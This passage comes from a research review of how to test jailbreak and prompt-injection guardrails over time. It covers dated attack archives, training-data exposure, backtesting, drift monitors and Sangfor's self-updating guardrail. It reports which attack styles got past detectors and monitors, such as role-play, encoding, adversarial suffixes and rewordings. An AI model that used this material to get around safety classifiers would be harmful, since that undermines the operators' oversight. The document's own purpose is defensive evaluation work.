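| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | −0.35 |
| B | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| C | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| D | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours of P are A and B, at distances of 0.04 and 0.20, so its score is 0.12. The nearest neighbours of Q are D and C, at 0.20 and 0.72, so its score is 0.46.

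Ming and colleagues score each training example against all the others and set the threshold for "far" at the 99th percentile of those scores. In the small example, A to D score 0.13, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 against one another. With only four examples, the highest score, 0.30, has to serve as the threshold. P scores below it and Q above it, so only Q counts as unfamiliar.

Sangfor uses this score to find new kinds of harm. It is less suited to finding new techniques, because an embedding mostly reflects a text's topic and wording. The past-tense rewordings that often defeated GPT-4o would probably score as familiar, because they share the direct request's topic and most of its words. An attack that spreads a request over several innocent-looking messages would probably also score as familiar if the tester scores each message separately. Conversely, an old role-play technique applied to an unusual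 subject will look new.

Part of this problem comes from the harmful request itself. Testers can reduce it by using the division of a prompt into exploit and payload that Piet and colleagues introduced, and giving every attack they score the same payload. The remaining differences are then mostly in the exploit. Outside testers also lack the training set, so they have to measure distance from public attacks that predate the dividing date. Their score measures how unusual an attack is compared with the public record, which may differ from what the defence trained on.

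The score is therefore most useful for finding near-copies. A low score is a reason for an expert to compare the attack with its neighbours and decide whether it only rewords one of them. An attack with a high score should enter the test set only if someone can also say what is new about how it works.

### Checking for exposure

Dates show whether a defence could have trained on an attack. When the training data is public, a tester can also search it for the attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) did this for detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The method also applies to jailbreaks.

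PIGuard, one of the detectors, has a public training set. Liu searched it for the first 80 characters of every attack in BIPIA, a public benchmark of injections, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections built from test-half attacks and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark built around agents' tools. A comparison of open guardrails published in November 2025 had used BIPIA tasks to conclude that PIGuard was effective against injections hidden in documents.

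The search for matching text did not predict the size of this failure, since the test-half attacks were absent from the training set. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, and BIPIA's two halves share a source and a way of inserting attacks into emails and tables. Removing the attacks that PIGuard had trained on lowered its detection rate by less than 3 points, from 97.9%. Date-based splits have the same weakness if new attacks on an old benchmark reuse its template, because the defence will recognise the template despite the later dates.

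Liu also found a case in which exposure did not help. PIGuard's training set contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another collection, as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside product listings that an agent's tools returned, PIGuard's detection rate was 52.1% for those it had trained on and 55.8% for the other nine. Finding an attack's text in the training data is still a reason to exclude it from the test, but it doesn't show that the training affected detection. An attack may also have been in the training data even if a search doesn't find it, because an exact search misses paraphrases and, as Liu notes, gives only a lower limit on the overlap.

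For one model, Liu relied on dates instead. Llama 3.1 8B's training data ends in December 2023, six months before the release of AgentDojo, and Liu concludes that the model cannot have memorised the benchmark. But that date is a pretraining cutoff. Meta's report on the Llama 3 models dates from July 2024, after AgentDojo came out, so later training could have included the benchmark, although this is unlikely.

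When the training data is secret, a tester can only look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested ten models with thirteen attack methods on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, which was released in early 2024. Several newer models resisted much better, so the researchers ran two behavioural experiments to check whether those models had simply been trained on HarmBench.

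In the first experiment, they wrote new harmful requests with little overlap with HarmBench and repeated the attacks. The gap between older and newer models shrank only slightly, from 40.2 points to 36.0, and they concluded that the newer models' robustness was real. Those figures compare two older models with the two strongest newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published rates for all nine models in the experiment are less reassuring:

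| Average attack success rate | Four older models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 54.8% | 39.7% |
| New requests | 48.4% | 42.5% |

The gap falls from about 15 points to about 6. Older models did better on the new requests than on HarmBench, and newer models did worse. We would expect this if some newer models had trained on HarmBench or something similar, but a different mix of subjects in the new set could also cause it.

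Two of the strongest attacks drew no harmful answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max when they carried HarmBench requests, but succeeded 74% and 66% of the time with the new requests. Xu and colleagues count the model's near-zero rates among the evidence for recent advances in safety training. A jump this large suggests exposure to HarmBench, a filter that blocks known prompts, or a fault in one of the runs. The first attack's success rate rose only from 5% to 8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stayed at zero on o1-mini.

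In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues deliberately exposed two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, to HarmBench by fine-tuning them on it, then attacked them again. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new requests. The HarmBench rate was still 32.1%, against 19.8% for the two strongest newer models, so exposure closed more than two thirds of the gap but not all of it. That makes exposure a larger factor than their conclusion suggests. The similar improvement on the new requests means the models had learned to refuse more generally, so the first experiment can't rule out exposure. A model that had trained on HarmBench could pass it, as these two nearly did.

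Xu and colleagues describe both fine-tuned models as older than HarmBench, but the Qwen2.5 report they cite dates from December 2024, about ten months after HarmBench came out. If Qwen2.5-7B had trained on HarmBench, it was a poor choice for a model with no exposure to it.

Both experiments used the same thirteen attack methods throughout, so they test exposure to requests and can't show whether the newer models had trained on the methods. A temporal holdout has to keep the harmful requests fixed and compare attack techniques from before and after the dividing date. New requests are worth running too, because a model that refuses an attack with a famous request but answers the same attack with an unfamiliar one has probably learned to refuse that particular request.

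### A claim about attacks published after release

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 of a detector from the company Protect AI showed "a complete failure to generalize to attacks published after its release," which sounds like the result of a temporal holdout. The researchers tested this detector, their own small guardrail and several others. They scored each with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The Protect AI detector scored 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, some of which, the researchers acknowledge, may repeat public attacks. It scored 0.000 on 200 records from JBB-Behaviors, part of the public benchmark JailbreakBench.

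Supporting that claim would require a release date for the detector and a later date for each attack, but the paper gives neither. Liu dates the detector to 2024, and Xu and colleagues cite JailbreakBench as a 2024 paper, so the years don't show which came first. The benchmark's date wouldn't settle the question anyway, because benchmark builders often take requests from older collections.

The test set also probably contains no attacks in the relevant sense. Neves and colleagues describe its records only as benign or harmful and name no jailbreak technique in them. If the harmful records are plain requests, as that description suggests, they contain nothing for the Protect AI detector to find, because its developers built it to detect prompt injection, and openly asking for something harmful isn't injection. We would then expect the detector to catch none of these requests even on the day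 of its release, so missing them would not show how it ages.

The score itself has a further problem. Neves and colleagues say that each F1 in their comparison is the best that a detector reached at any threshold. Most of the published rates fit a set of 100 harmful and 100 benign records. On such a set, a detector that flags everything catches all 100 harmful records and raises 100 false alarms, which gives

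$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100}{2 \times 100 + 100 + 0} = 0.667.$$

Any detector can reach an F1 of 0.667 by lowering its threshold until it flags every record, so a best F1 of 0.000 is impossible. The 0.000 must come from a single fixed threshold, at which the detector flagged 1% of the benign records and none of the harmful ones. The detector scored a random harmful record above a random benign one 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. GuardNet's own F1 on the set was 0.714, not far above 0.667, and it falsely flagged 53% of the benign records.

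A fair test of the claim would use injection techniques that first appeared after the detector's exact release date, each with a dated public record. It would place them in the same kind of text as older injections the detector is known to catch, and fix the detection threshold in advance.

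## Replaying dated attacks against a defence trained on earlier ones

A tester who has dated the attacks in an archive can run a backtest immediately. The order of the steps matters because any choice the tester makes after looking at the later attacks brings knowledge of them into the defence.

1. Pick a past dividing date. Collect only attacks and harmless messages from before it and, if possible, a base model from before it too. A team that saved a copy of its defence on that date should test the copy and skip steps 3 and 4.
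2. Group the attacks by technique and give each group the date of its earliest public record, so that copies of one technique can't fall on both sides of the dividing date.
3. Train the defence on the earlier material, holding back the most recent part of it.
4. Use that held-back part to choose the settings, such as the score above which a guardrail blocks a message.
5. Freeze the defence and cut the later period into windows of equal length, such as months.
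6. Run the defence on each window's attacks and on harmless messages from the same window. Record the false negative rate for each technique and the false positive rate.
7. Pool all the attacks, split them at random, and train and test a second copy of the defence. The gap between the two results shows how much a random split would have flattered it.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with another dividing date, since one date gives only one sample of what attackers did next.

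Most of this method comes from malware detection, where researchers have much more dated material. When Pendlebury and colleagues tuned malware detectors on a year of data, they trained on the first eight months and chose the settings on the next four. They advise using the shortest window that holds enough items, and they used one-month windows to keep at least 1,000 apps in nearly every one. A jailbreak archive may well have 1,000 prompts for a given month, but it will have only a handful of new techniques, so window length should depend on the number of new techniques.

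### Three rules from malware detection

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

- Everything in the training set must be older than everything in the test set.
- Within each test window, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test set must match the share that users meet, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

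They then measured what happens when a tester breaks the rules. They took 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and ran two published detectors on them, Drebin and MaMaDroid. With 10% malware in both the training and test sets, the F1 scores were:

| How the tester divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
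| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The training set then includes samples from nearly every malware family, whereas a real detector has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained.

Breaking the third rule distorted the results even more. When the researchers kept the dates in order but used 90% malware in both sets, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. A detector that flags every app would score about 0.95 on that test set, so neither score is evidence that the detector can tell malware from safe apps. MaMaDroid's developers originally reported an F1 of up to 0.99, on data that was 86% malware.

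A test that breaks the rules can also produce a score that is too low. In a 2024 extension with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, Pendlebury and colleagues found that Drebin scored 0.30 when its malware and harmless apps came from different periods and 0.47 when the test followed all the rules. A tester therefore can't correct the score from a badly dated test by simply lowering it.

All three rules carry over to jailbreaks. If the harmless messages come from 2023 and the jailbreaks from 2025, a guardrail can tell them apart by the products they mention. The ratio of jailbreaks to harmless messages matters because jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic. Piet and colleagues' 2023 benchmark has one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts. On that benchmark, a detector that catches 95.8% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 3,700 correct alarms and 20 false ones. If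 only one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak, every million messages produce about 960 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about half of the detector's alarms are wrong.

The detector has the same false negative and false positive rates in both cases. This is a reason to report those two rates for a guardrail instead of F1, which changes with the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. Each operator can then work out how many alarms to expect from its own traffic.

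### Summarising a decline in one number

A backtest produces one score per window, which makes two defences awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the series with a metric they call area under time. If a defence scores $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$ in $N$ successive windows, then

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1}{2} + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \frac{s_N}{2}\right).$$

This is the area under the line that joins the scores, scaled so that a defence with a perfect score in every window gets 1. Suppose a guardrail's recall, the share of jailbreaks it catches, is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93 in four successive months. Then

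$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{0.495 + 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.465}{3} = 0.96.$$

The plain average of the four scores is also 0.96, because the decline is steady. The two measures can differ when the decline is uneven, because the area under time gives the first and last windows half the weight of those in between. A guardrail with recall of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.87 has the same plain average but an area under time of 0.97. That is slightly better than the first guardrail, even though its misses jumped to 13% of jailbreaks in the last window. The last score is more useful than the summary for deciding whether to keep the guardrail in service.

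The 2024 extension contains a real case of the summary hiding something. Over 48 months, Drebin and DeepDrebin, a deep-learning detector that uses the same features, had nearly identical areas under time (0.50 and 0.49). Pendlebury and colleagues then calculated the metric separately for each year:

| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 13 to 24 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
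| 25 to 36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 37 to 48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Which detector is better depends on how long its owner will leave it unchanged. The original study stopped after 24 months and found the deep-learning detector more robust, but that lead disappeared over the longer period. The decline was also uneven. Drebin's score was 0.55 for months 43 to 45 and 0.14 for the next three, so ending the test three months earlier would have given a very different final score.

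### A dated archive of jailbreaks from 2023

JailbreaksOverTime, a benchmark by Piet and colleagues, applies the same approach to jailbreaks. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, taken from three sources.

Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on whether they worked. A template is an exploit with a gap for the harmful request. The researchers kept 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site. They dated each one by the day it received the most net votes (votes for minus votes against) and ignored its earlier votes.

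The site recorded votes but not how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated usage. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, each with an even chance of coming from a "novice" or an "experienced" user. Novices picked templates in proportion to their net votes, and experienced users picked them in proportion to how fast their votes were rising. For example, if template A has 60 votes and gains none, B has 30 and gains one a day, and C has 10 and gains four a day, novices choose A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and experienced users choose them 0%, 20% and 80% of the time. On average, A then makes up 30% of the day's jailbreaks, B 25% and C 45%. Ten draws a day over the ten months gave 3,000 jailbreaks.

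Another 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers started with the 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks and rejected about two thirds of them. Many of the rejected prompts were long role-play stories that work for only one request, and others contained no jailbreak. Backtests built from public archives will probably need similar checks, because a harmless prompt mislabelled as a jailbreak counts as a miss when the defence correctly lets it through.

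The harmless prompts came from the same months of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. To check these for jailbreaks, the researchers read 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a test model and found 54 jailbreaks. Finally, they added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

### What happened to the fixed detector

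Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it over the other nine. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week on all the data so far. In one, people labelled each week's prompts. In the other, the previous week's detector labelled them and the researchers treated its answers as correct. Over the whole test period, the shares of jailbreaks caught were:

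| Detector | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector without new human labels worked as well as retraining it with them. The researchers attribute this to how slowly jailbreaks change. If each week's jailbreaks resemble the previous week's, the detector labels nearly all of them correctly and can then learn from the small differences.

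The method failed when the detector started from too little data. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelled detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while a detector that the researchers never updated caught 98.0%. A detector with the same start that they kept updating with human labels still caught 99.8%. Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about, to save computing time, also lowered its score, to 97.8%.

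The 95.8% and 99.7% measure different things, however. The fixed detector was nine months old by the end of the year, whereas the retrained detector was never more than a week old when it classified a new prompt. Most of each week's prompts probably used templates the retrained detector had already trained on, because a template that collects votes stays popular for months. Its 99.7% is a good estimate of the performance an operator gets from weekly retraining, but a poor estimate of how well a detector generalizes to later attacks.

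The fixed detector's result has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its 5.5% miss rate includes prompts that use first-month templates, which it should catch easily. If half of December's prompts used such templates and it caught all of them, it would have missed 11% of the rest. To measure how well a detector generalizes to later attacks with this archive, a tester could score each template only in the first week it appears and count it once.

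### How much the archive can show

The decline is real in that retraining removed it, and it is unlikely to be an accident of training. Piet and colleagues ran the main comparison ten times with different random seeds, and the fixed detector's 95.8% had a margin of 2 points, about half the gap to 99.7%. But the attacks were the same in every run, so the margin doesn't show how the detector would have done against attacks invented in a different year.

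The small number of templates limits the evidence much more. Two of the 76 never got enough votes to be sampled, so about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 74 templates. The last month of the benchmark has roughly 300 of these prompts plus some from the forums, so a false negative rate of 5.5% means around 20 misses. A template that makes up 5% of the sample appears about 15 times in a month, so one or two templates could account for most of the rise.

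The dates also have errors, which bias the result in opposite directions. One error is that people had often been using a template for some time before its peak day. The researchers checked for forum prompts that appeared to be copies of JailbreakChat templates and removed 18 whose dates conflicted with the template's peak day. We would expect such conflicts if people used some templates before the date the benchmark gives them. A template posted in March that peaked in June is missing from the detector's training data, although a real defender could have trained on it in March. This makes the fixed detector look worse than a real one of the same age.

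The base model probably makes the detector look better. The researchers built the detector from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The model's training text may discuss every template in the archive, and Meta could have trained it to refuse them. The researchers' own training data obey the first rule, but the base model breaks it. Rebuilding the detector from a model that predates March 2023 would remove the leak but weaken the detector. A fixed detector built from TinyLlama, which is about a third of the size, caught 93.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, against 98.0% for the larger one. That makes it hard to separate the effect of a base model's age from the effect of its size.

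The conclusion that jailbreaks change slowly depends on which ones the researchers collected. They left out conversations that build up to a request over several messages, prompts written for a single request, and automatically generated attacks. Automated attacks were one of the main new developments of 2023, so the benchmark excludes some of that year's fastest change by design. It covers only templates that people wrote by hand and shared on a website, which are a reasonable sample of casual misuse at that time.

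The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. In their archive, jailbreaks changed because the chatbots of 2023 stopped answering the old ones and users voted for those that still worked. Nobody was trying to evade this detector, which did not yet exist. Any backtest of a rebuilt defence has this limitation, because past attackers cannot have responded to it. Malware researchers have the same problem. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificially created worst case of change over time and leave it to separate tests.

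For these reasons, the 5.5% is best read as evidence that a fixed detector becomes less effective over time, even against ordinary users who recycle known material. It doesn't measure how often a technique invented nine months after training will get through.

### Attacks missing from the archive

Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two kinds of automated attack it had never trained on. One searches for stealthy jailbreak wording, and the other for strings to attach to a request. They generated 32 attacks of the first kind and 24 of the second and combined each with 50 harmful requests, which gave 1,600 and 1,200 prompts.

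They also ran a second method on the same prompts, which they call active monitoring. It looks at what a prompt does to a model instead of how the prompt is worded, in three steps:

1. A toxicity filter checks the model's answer to the user's prompt. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the suspected template from the harmful request. It did this correctly in 95% of the cases the researchers checked.
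3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it counts the template as a jailbreak.

The third step counts kinds of harm because some prompts produce the same answer whatever request the system inserts. A long violent story, for example, may produce ten violent answers but only one kind of harm. A general-purpose jailbreak gets the model to answer each inserted request.

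On the main benchmark, active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had obtained a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, whereas the retrained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts. The order reversed on the automated attacks. These figures cover only the attempts that obtained a harmful answer:

| Automated attack | Attempts that succeeded | Caught by retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
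|---|---|---|---|
| Search for stealthy wording | 77% | 10% | 51% |
| Search for attached strings | 74% | 14% | 79% |

The detector caught 99.7% of the dated jailbreaks but only about one in eight of the automated attacks. This means it can't have scored so well on the archive just by recognising harmful requests instead of jailbreak templates. Every jailbreak in the archive contains a harmful request, but so did the automated attacks, and a detector that had learned only to recognise the requests should have caught many more of them.

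The 10% and 14% come from a retrospective split, so they don't measure forward generalization. Researchers published both kinds of attack in July and October 2023, while the archive was still running. The attacks are absent from the training data because Piet and colleagues chose to collect only jailbreaks that people had written. This is the same test as leaving out a family, so it doesn't show how often attackers come up with new mechanisms.

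The retrained detector's overall miss rate depends heavily on how often future techniques use a new mechanism. Section 2's formula, which applies to a guardrail's misses as well as to successful attacks, can be used with assumed miss rates of 0.3% on variations of known jailbreaks and 88% on new mechanisms. If 1% of future techniques use a new mechanism, the detector misses 1.2% of all future techniques. If 10% do, it misses 9.1%. The benchmark's archive contains almost no new mechanisms, so a tester can't use it to choose between these two estimates.

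Active monitoring is slow and expensive, and it works only after the model has given a harmful answer. The researchers suggest using it to find new jailbreaks for people to examine and add to the detector's training set. A backtester can also use it to search the later part of an archive for jailbreaks that the labels missed. A detector trained on early jailbreaks is a poor tool for this because it will miss the attacks that the test needs.

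### Late attacks that copy early ones

Even an archive with perfect dates can make a defence look better than it is. Researchers in drug discovery also split their data by date, and *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (Wallach and Heifets, 2017) cites a finding by Kearnes and colleagues that many of the later molecules can be near-duplicates of earlier ones, even though no data leaks across the cutoff date. This happens because chemists tend to work close to the best molecules they already have. A model can then score well by recognising small changes to molecules in its training data.

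People develop jailbreak templates by copying one that works and changing the story or the closing instructions. A backtest that counts each copy as a new attack will mostly measure how well the defence recognises attacks it was trained on. Grouping attacks by technique in step 2 of the procedure removes the obvious copies, but some will remain.

Wallach and Heifets offer a quick check, in which a test is too easy if a nearest-neighbour classifier does well on it. This classifier gives each test item the label of the most similar training item, so it can only memorise. On one benchmark with 560 drug targets, it ranked an active molecule above an inactive one 76% of the time on average, against 85% for the best of the three more sophisticated methods, even though the benchmark was designed to keep similar molecules from appearing in both the training and test sets. For jailbreaks, the tester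 would label each late prompt, harmless or not, according to its closest match among the early prompts. If this method catches nearly as many late jailbreaks as the defence does, the backtest contains little that is new.

They also show why it isn't enough to confirm that the late items are far from the early ones. Their measure of bias adds two differences:

$$B = (AA - AI) + (II - IA).$$

In jailbreak terms, $AA$ is roughly the average similarity between a late jailbreak and its nearest early jailbreak, and $AI$ is its similarity to the nearest early harmless prompt. $II$ and $IA$ are the similarities of a late harmless prompt to its nearest early harmless prompt and its nearest early jailbreak. Take two archives:

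| | $AA$ | $AI$ | $II$ | $IA$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late jailbreaks close to early ones | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Late jailbreaks far from early ones | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both archives are equally easy for the defence, even though the late jailbreaks in the second look much newer, because each late jailbreak is still far closer to old jailbreaks than to any harmless prompt. The novelty score in the previous section would not show this, since it measures only the distance to known attacks. The problem is likely to arise when the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts come from different places, as in JailbreaksOverTime, where long templates from a jailbreak website are mixed with ordinary chatbot conversations. Including harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, such as long role-play games with innocent requests, would make the test harder and more realistic.

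If most of the jailbreaks an operator meets are copies of earlier attacks, a test set full of copies gives the right estimate for that operator's traffic, but not for newly invented attacks. A tester can cover both by reporting one miss rate for late attacks that closely resemble an early one and another for the rest, along with the number of techniques in each group.

### Attacks inserted at an artificial date

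Some studies of change over time use real jailbreaks but no real dates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether an automatic monitor can detect changes in a safety classifier's inputs. The monitor compares the classifier's most recent scores with scores from an earlier reference period and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a set amount.

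Leong fed each classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. One of the five sources, labelled "temporal", consists of jailbreaks from three public collections. In a separate check of two classifiers with these jailbreaks, the monitor raised a valid alarm in 17 of 20 runs, on average about 33 prompts after the source changed.

Leong states that this is "not a chronological split". The program doesn't read the jailbreaks' dates, and nothing shows that they are newer than the classifiers' training data. Prompt 501 also marks the switch from harmless to harmful material, so an alarm may mean only that harmful prompts have arrived. Even a classifier that recognises every one of those jailbreaks would trigger the alarm, because its scores would jump. The experiment measures how quickly the monitor reacts but, unlike a backtest, doesn't measure how much the defence misses.

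Leong also collected 22 harmful prompts with added strings that had fooled one classifier into scoring them as safe, and fed them to that classifier's monitor. The monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. To a monitor that uses only the classifier's scores, a successful attack looks like ordinary traffic. An operator who relies on such a monitor to decide when to retrain a guardrail will learn of the attacks that the guardrail recognises but may not learn of those it misses. Finding the missed attacks requires independently labelled examples, which a dated archive can supply.

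A block of 300 consecutive jailbreaks is also easy to notice. When Leong simulated mixing altered prompts into harmless traffic at a constant rate, the altered prompts had to make up at least 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them in 80% of runs. A new jailbreak technique usually starts as a tiny share of an operator's messages. To test dated attacks with this design, a tester would use only jailbreaks that first appeared after the classifier's dividing date, insert them in order of appearance at a realistic rate, and report both the classifier's misses and the monitor's alarms.

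## Freezing a defence and testing it on attacks as they appear

A backtest measures a defence against attacks that people wrote to get past something else. Once a company deploys the defence, attackers adapt their attacks to it. To include this effect in a test, the team has to finish the defence, release it and wait for new attacks.

### How a defence changes the attacks it receives

Drug discovery has a similar problem. Chemists use predictive models to decide which compounds to make next, so a model helps determine the data it will later be judged on. In *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, Kearnes (2020) argues that, contrary to common belief, a split by date is not equivalent to prospective validation. In prospective validation, the trained model helps choose the compounds that chemists then make and test, whereas in a split by date, chemists chose the newer compounds without the model's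 help. Kearnes concludes that a split by date can only show how a model would perform if nobody used it to make decisions.

A guardrail affects which attacks people keep using. Suppose it catches 90% of role-play jailbreaks and 40% of encoding jailbreaks. If the two are equally common in an archive from before its release, a backtest on that archive gives a false negative rate of 35%. After the release, attackers notice what gets through, and encoding soon makes up 90% of attempts. The guardrail now misses 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 55% of attempts, although it hasn't changed and neither technique is new.

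Attackers can also look for a weakness that only one defence has. Anthropic guarded its Claude models with one classifier that read users' messages and another that read the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found attacks that exploited the separation between the two. An archive of attacks from before that system existed would probably contain few designed to do this.

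Kearnes's standard therefore requires more than freezing a defence before collecting attacks. A team might freeze a guardrail, keep it on a private server and gather new jailbreaks from the web for six months. This prospective test would have correct dates and avoid the hindsight that can spoil a backtest. But nobody who wrote those jailbreaks would have been trying to beat that guardrail, so the result would leave out how attackers respond to it.

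Kearnes also argues that a prospective study validates a whole process, not just the model. Different chemists pick different compounds from the same predictions, so a fair comparison has to start from the same point and control for who makes the choices. Similarly, two teams collecting jailbreaks over the same summer may find different ones. To compare two guardrails, a team should freeze both on the same day and have the same people collect and judge the attacks.

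Prospective tests are expensive, and Kearnes accepts that they can't be required for every model. A split by date is still a useful check before a prospective test. For jailbreaks, this means running the backtest first, since there is little point in waiting months to test a guardrail that already fails on last year's attacks.

### The protocol

1. Freeze the defence and record everything that affects its behaviour: the model version, the guardrail's weights and blocking threshold, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Save a copy. If another company serves the model, ask it to keep that version available until the test ends.
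2. Write the plan and leave a dated copy with someone outside the team. It should state the first and last day of collection, the places the team will search, the harmful requests it will use, how it will score answers and the rule for admitting an attack.
3. Collect candidates until the last day without running any of them on the defence. Log each one with its earliest public record or, if it came from the operator's own traffic, its first appearance there.
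4. Apply the admission rule to the whole log and write down the reason for each rejection.
5. Run every admitted technique on the frozen copy once, with the same requests and the same number of attempts for each. Run harmless messages from the same months too.
6. Report the result for every admitted technique, including those that never worked, and the number of rejected candidates.

The rule for admitting attacks to the test set must not depend on how the defence under test responds. A workable rule might require that the technique first appeared within the window, that two people working separately agree its mechanism differs from that of the closest earlier technique, and that it obtains a harmful answer from a named reference model in at least four of 20 attempts. Without the reference model, the set would include attacks that don't work on any model, and the defence would get credit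 for stopping them. The reference model has to be capable enough to understand heavily disguised requests, or the rule will exclude the most sophisticated attacks.

Testing only once, at the end, prevents a team from ending the test after a good month or adjusting the threshold after a bad one. Teams will still want to run each attack as it arrives, because that gives earlier warning of problems. If the operator needs the warning, someone who can't change the plan should run the attacks. An urgent fix can go into the live system as long as the test continues on the frozen copy.

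Failed techniques belong in the report because readers need them to work out the share that got through. If twelve techniques meet the rule and three get through, readers of a report that describes only those three can't tell whether the defence stopped nine others or none.

### Collecting attacks from live traffic

An operator running a guardrail already receives new attacks. Sangfor has published a detailed record of what reached its guardrail in 2026 and the changes it made in response. Ming and colleagues call the updating system Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its first version, v0, went into service on 30 March 2026.

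An update starts with either a new jailbreak technique or a kind of harm that the guardrail has not been trained on. For a new technique, Sangfor's staff write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Customers usually report new kinds of harm, as when a bank notices that requests for help with gambling are getting through. Staff also review any group of at least 30 similar conversations that the novelty score marks as far from the training data.

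After staff confirm the threat, a software agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. A second agent checks the labels and keeps 50% to 70% of the examples, mainly those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about. A third trains a new version of the guardrail on everything kept so far and tests it. The new version goes into service if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates fresh data, and if it is between 90 and 95, the new version gets an extra stage of training. After two failed attempts, the threat goes to Sangfor's staff. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

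Fifteen threats needed an update between April and June 2026, and the system dealt with fourteen. The exception was an attack in languages for which the agents wrote poor training data. Ming and colleagues give scores for six threats, three of them techniques and three kinds of harm:

| Update | New threat | Type | F1 of v0 | F1 just before update | F1 after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 to v1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | technique | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
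| v1 to v2 | False claims about which country owns a territory | harm | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| v2 to v3 | Dangerous advice presented as safety advice | harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| v3 to v4 | Help with gambling | harm | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
| v4 to v5 | Role-play | technique | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| v5 to v6 | Requests disguised as mathematics | technique | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

The scores in the last column are all above 95 because the system doesn't release a version that scores lower. They show that the updates worked, but not how well the guardrail would handle anything else.

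Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on three published attacks of the same types as the three techniques, having kept these attacks out of the training data. These test sets contain only harmful prompts, so there can be no false alarms, and the share caught is $F_1/(2-F_1)$, with $F_1$ on a scale from 0 to 1. By this calculation, updating the guardrail raised the share caught from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 80% to 96% for role-play and from 63% to 86% for mathematics. The F1 scores after updating were higher, at 94, 98 and 92 out of 100, so reading them as the share caught would understate the misses.

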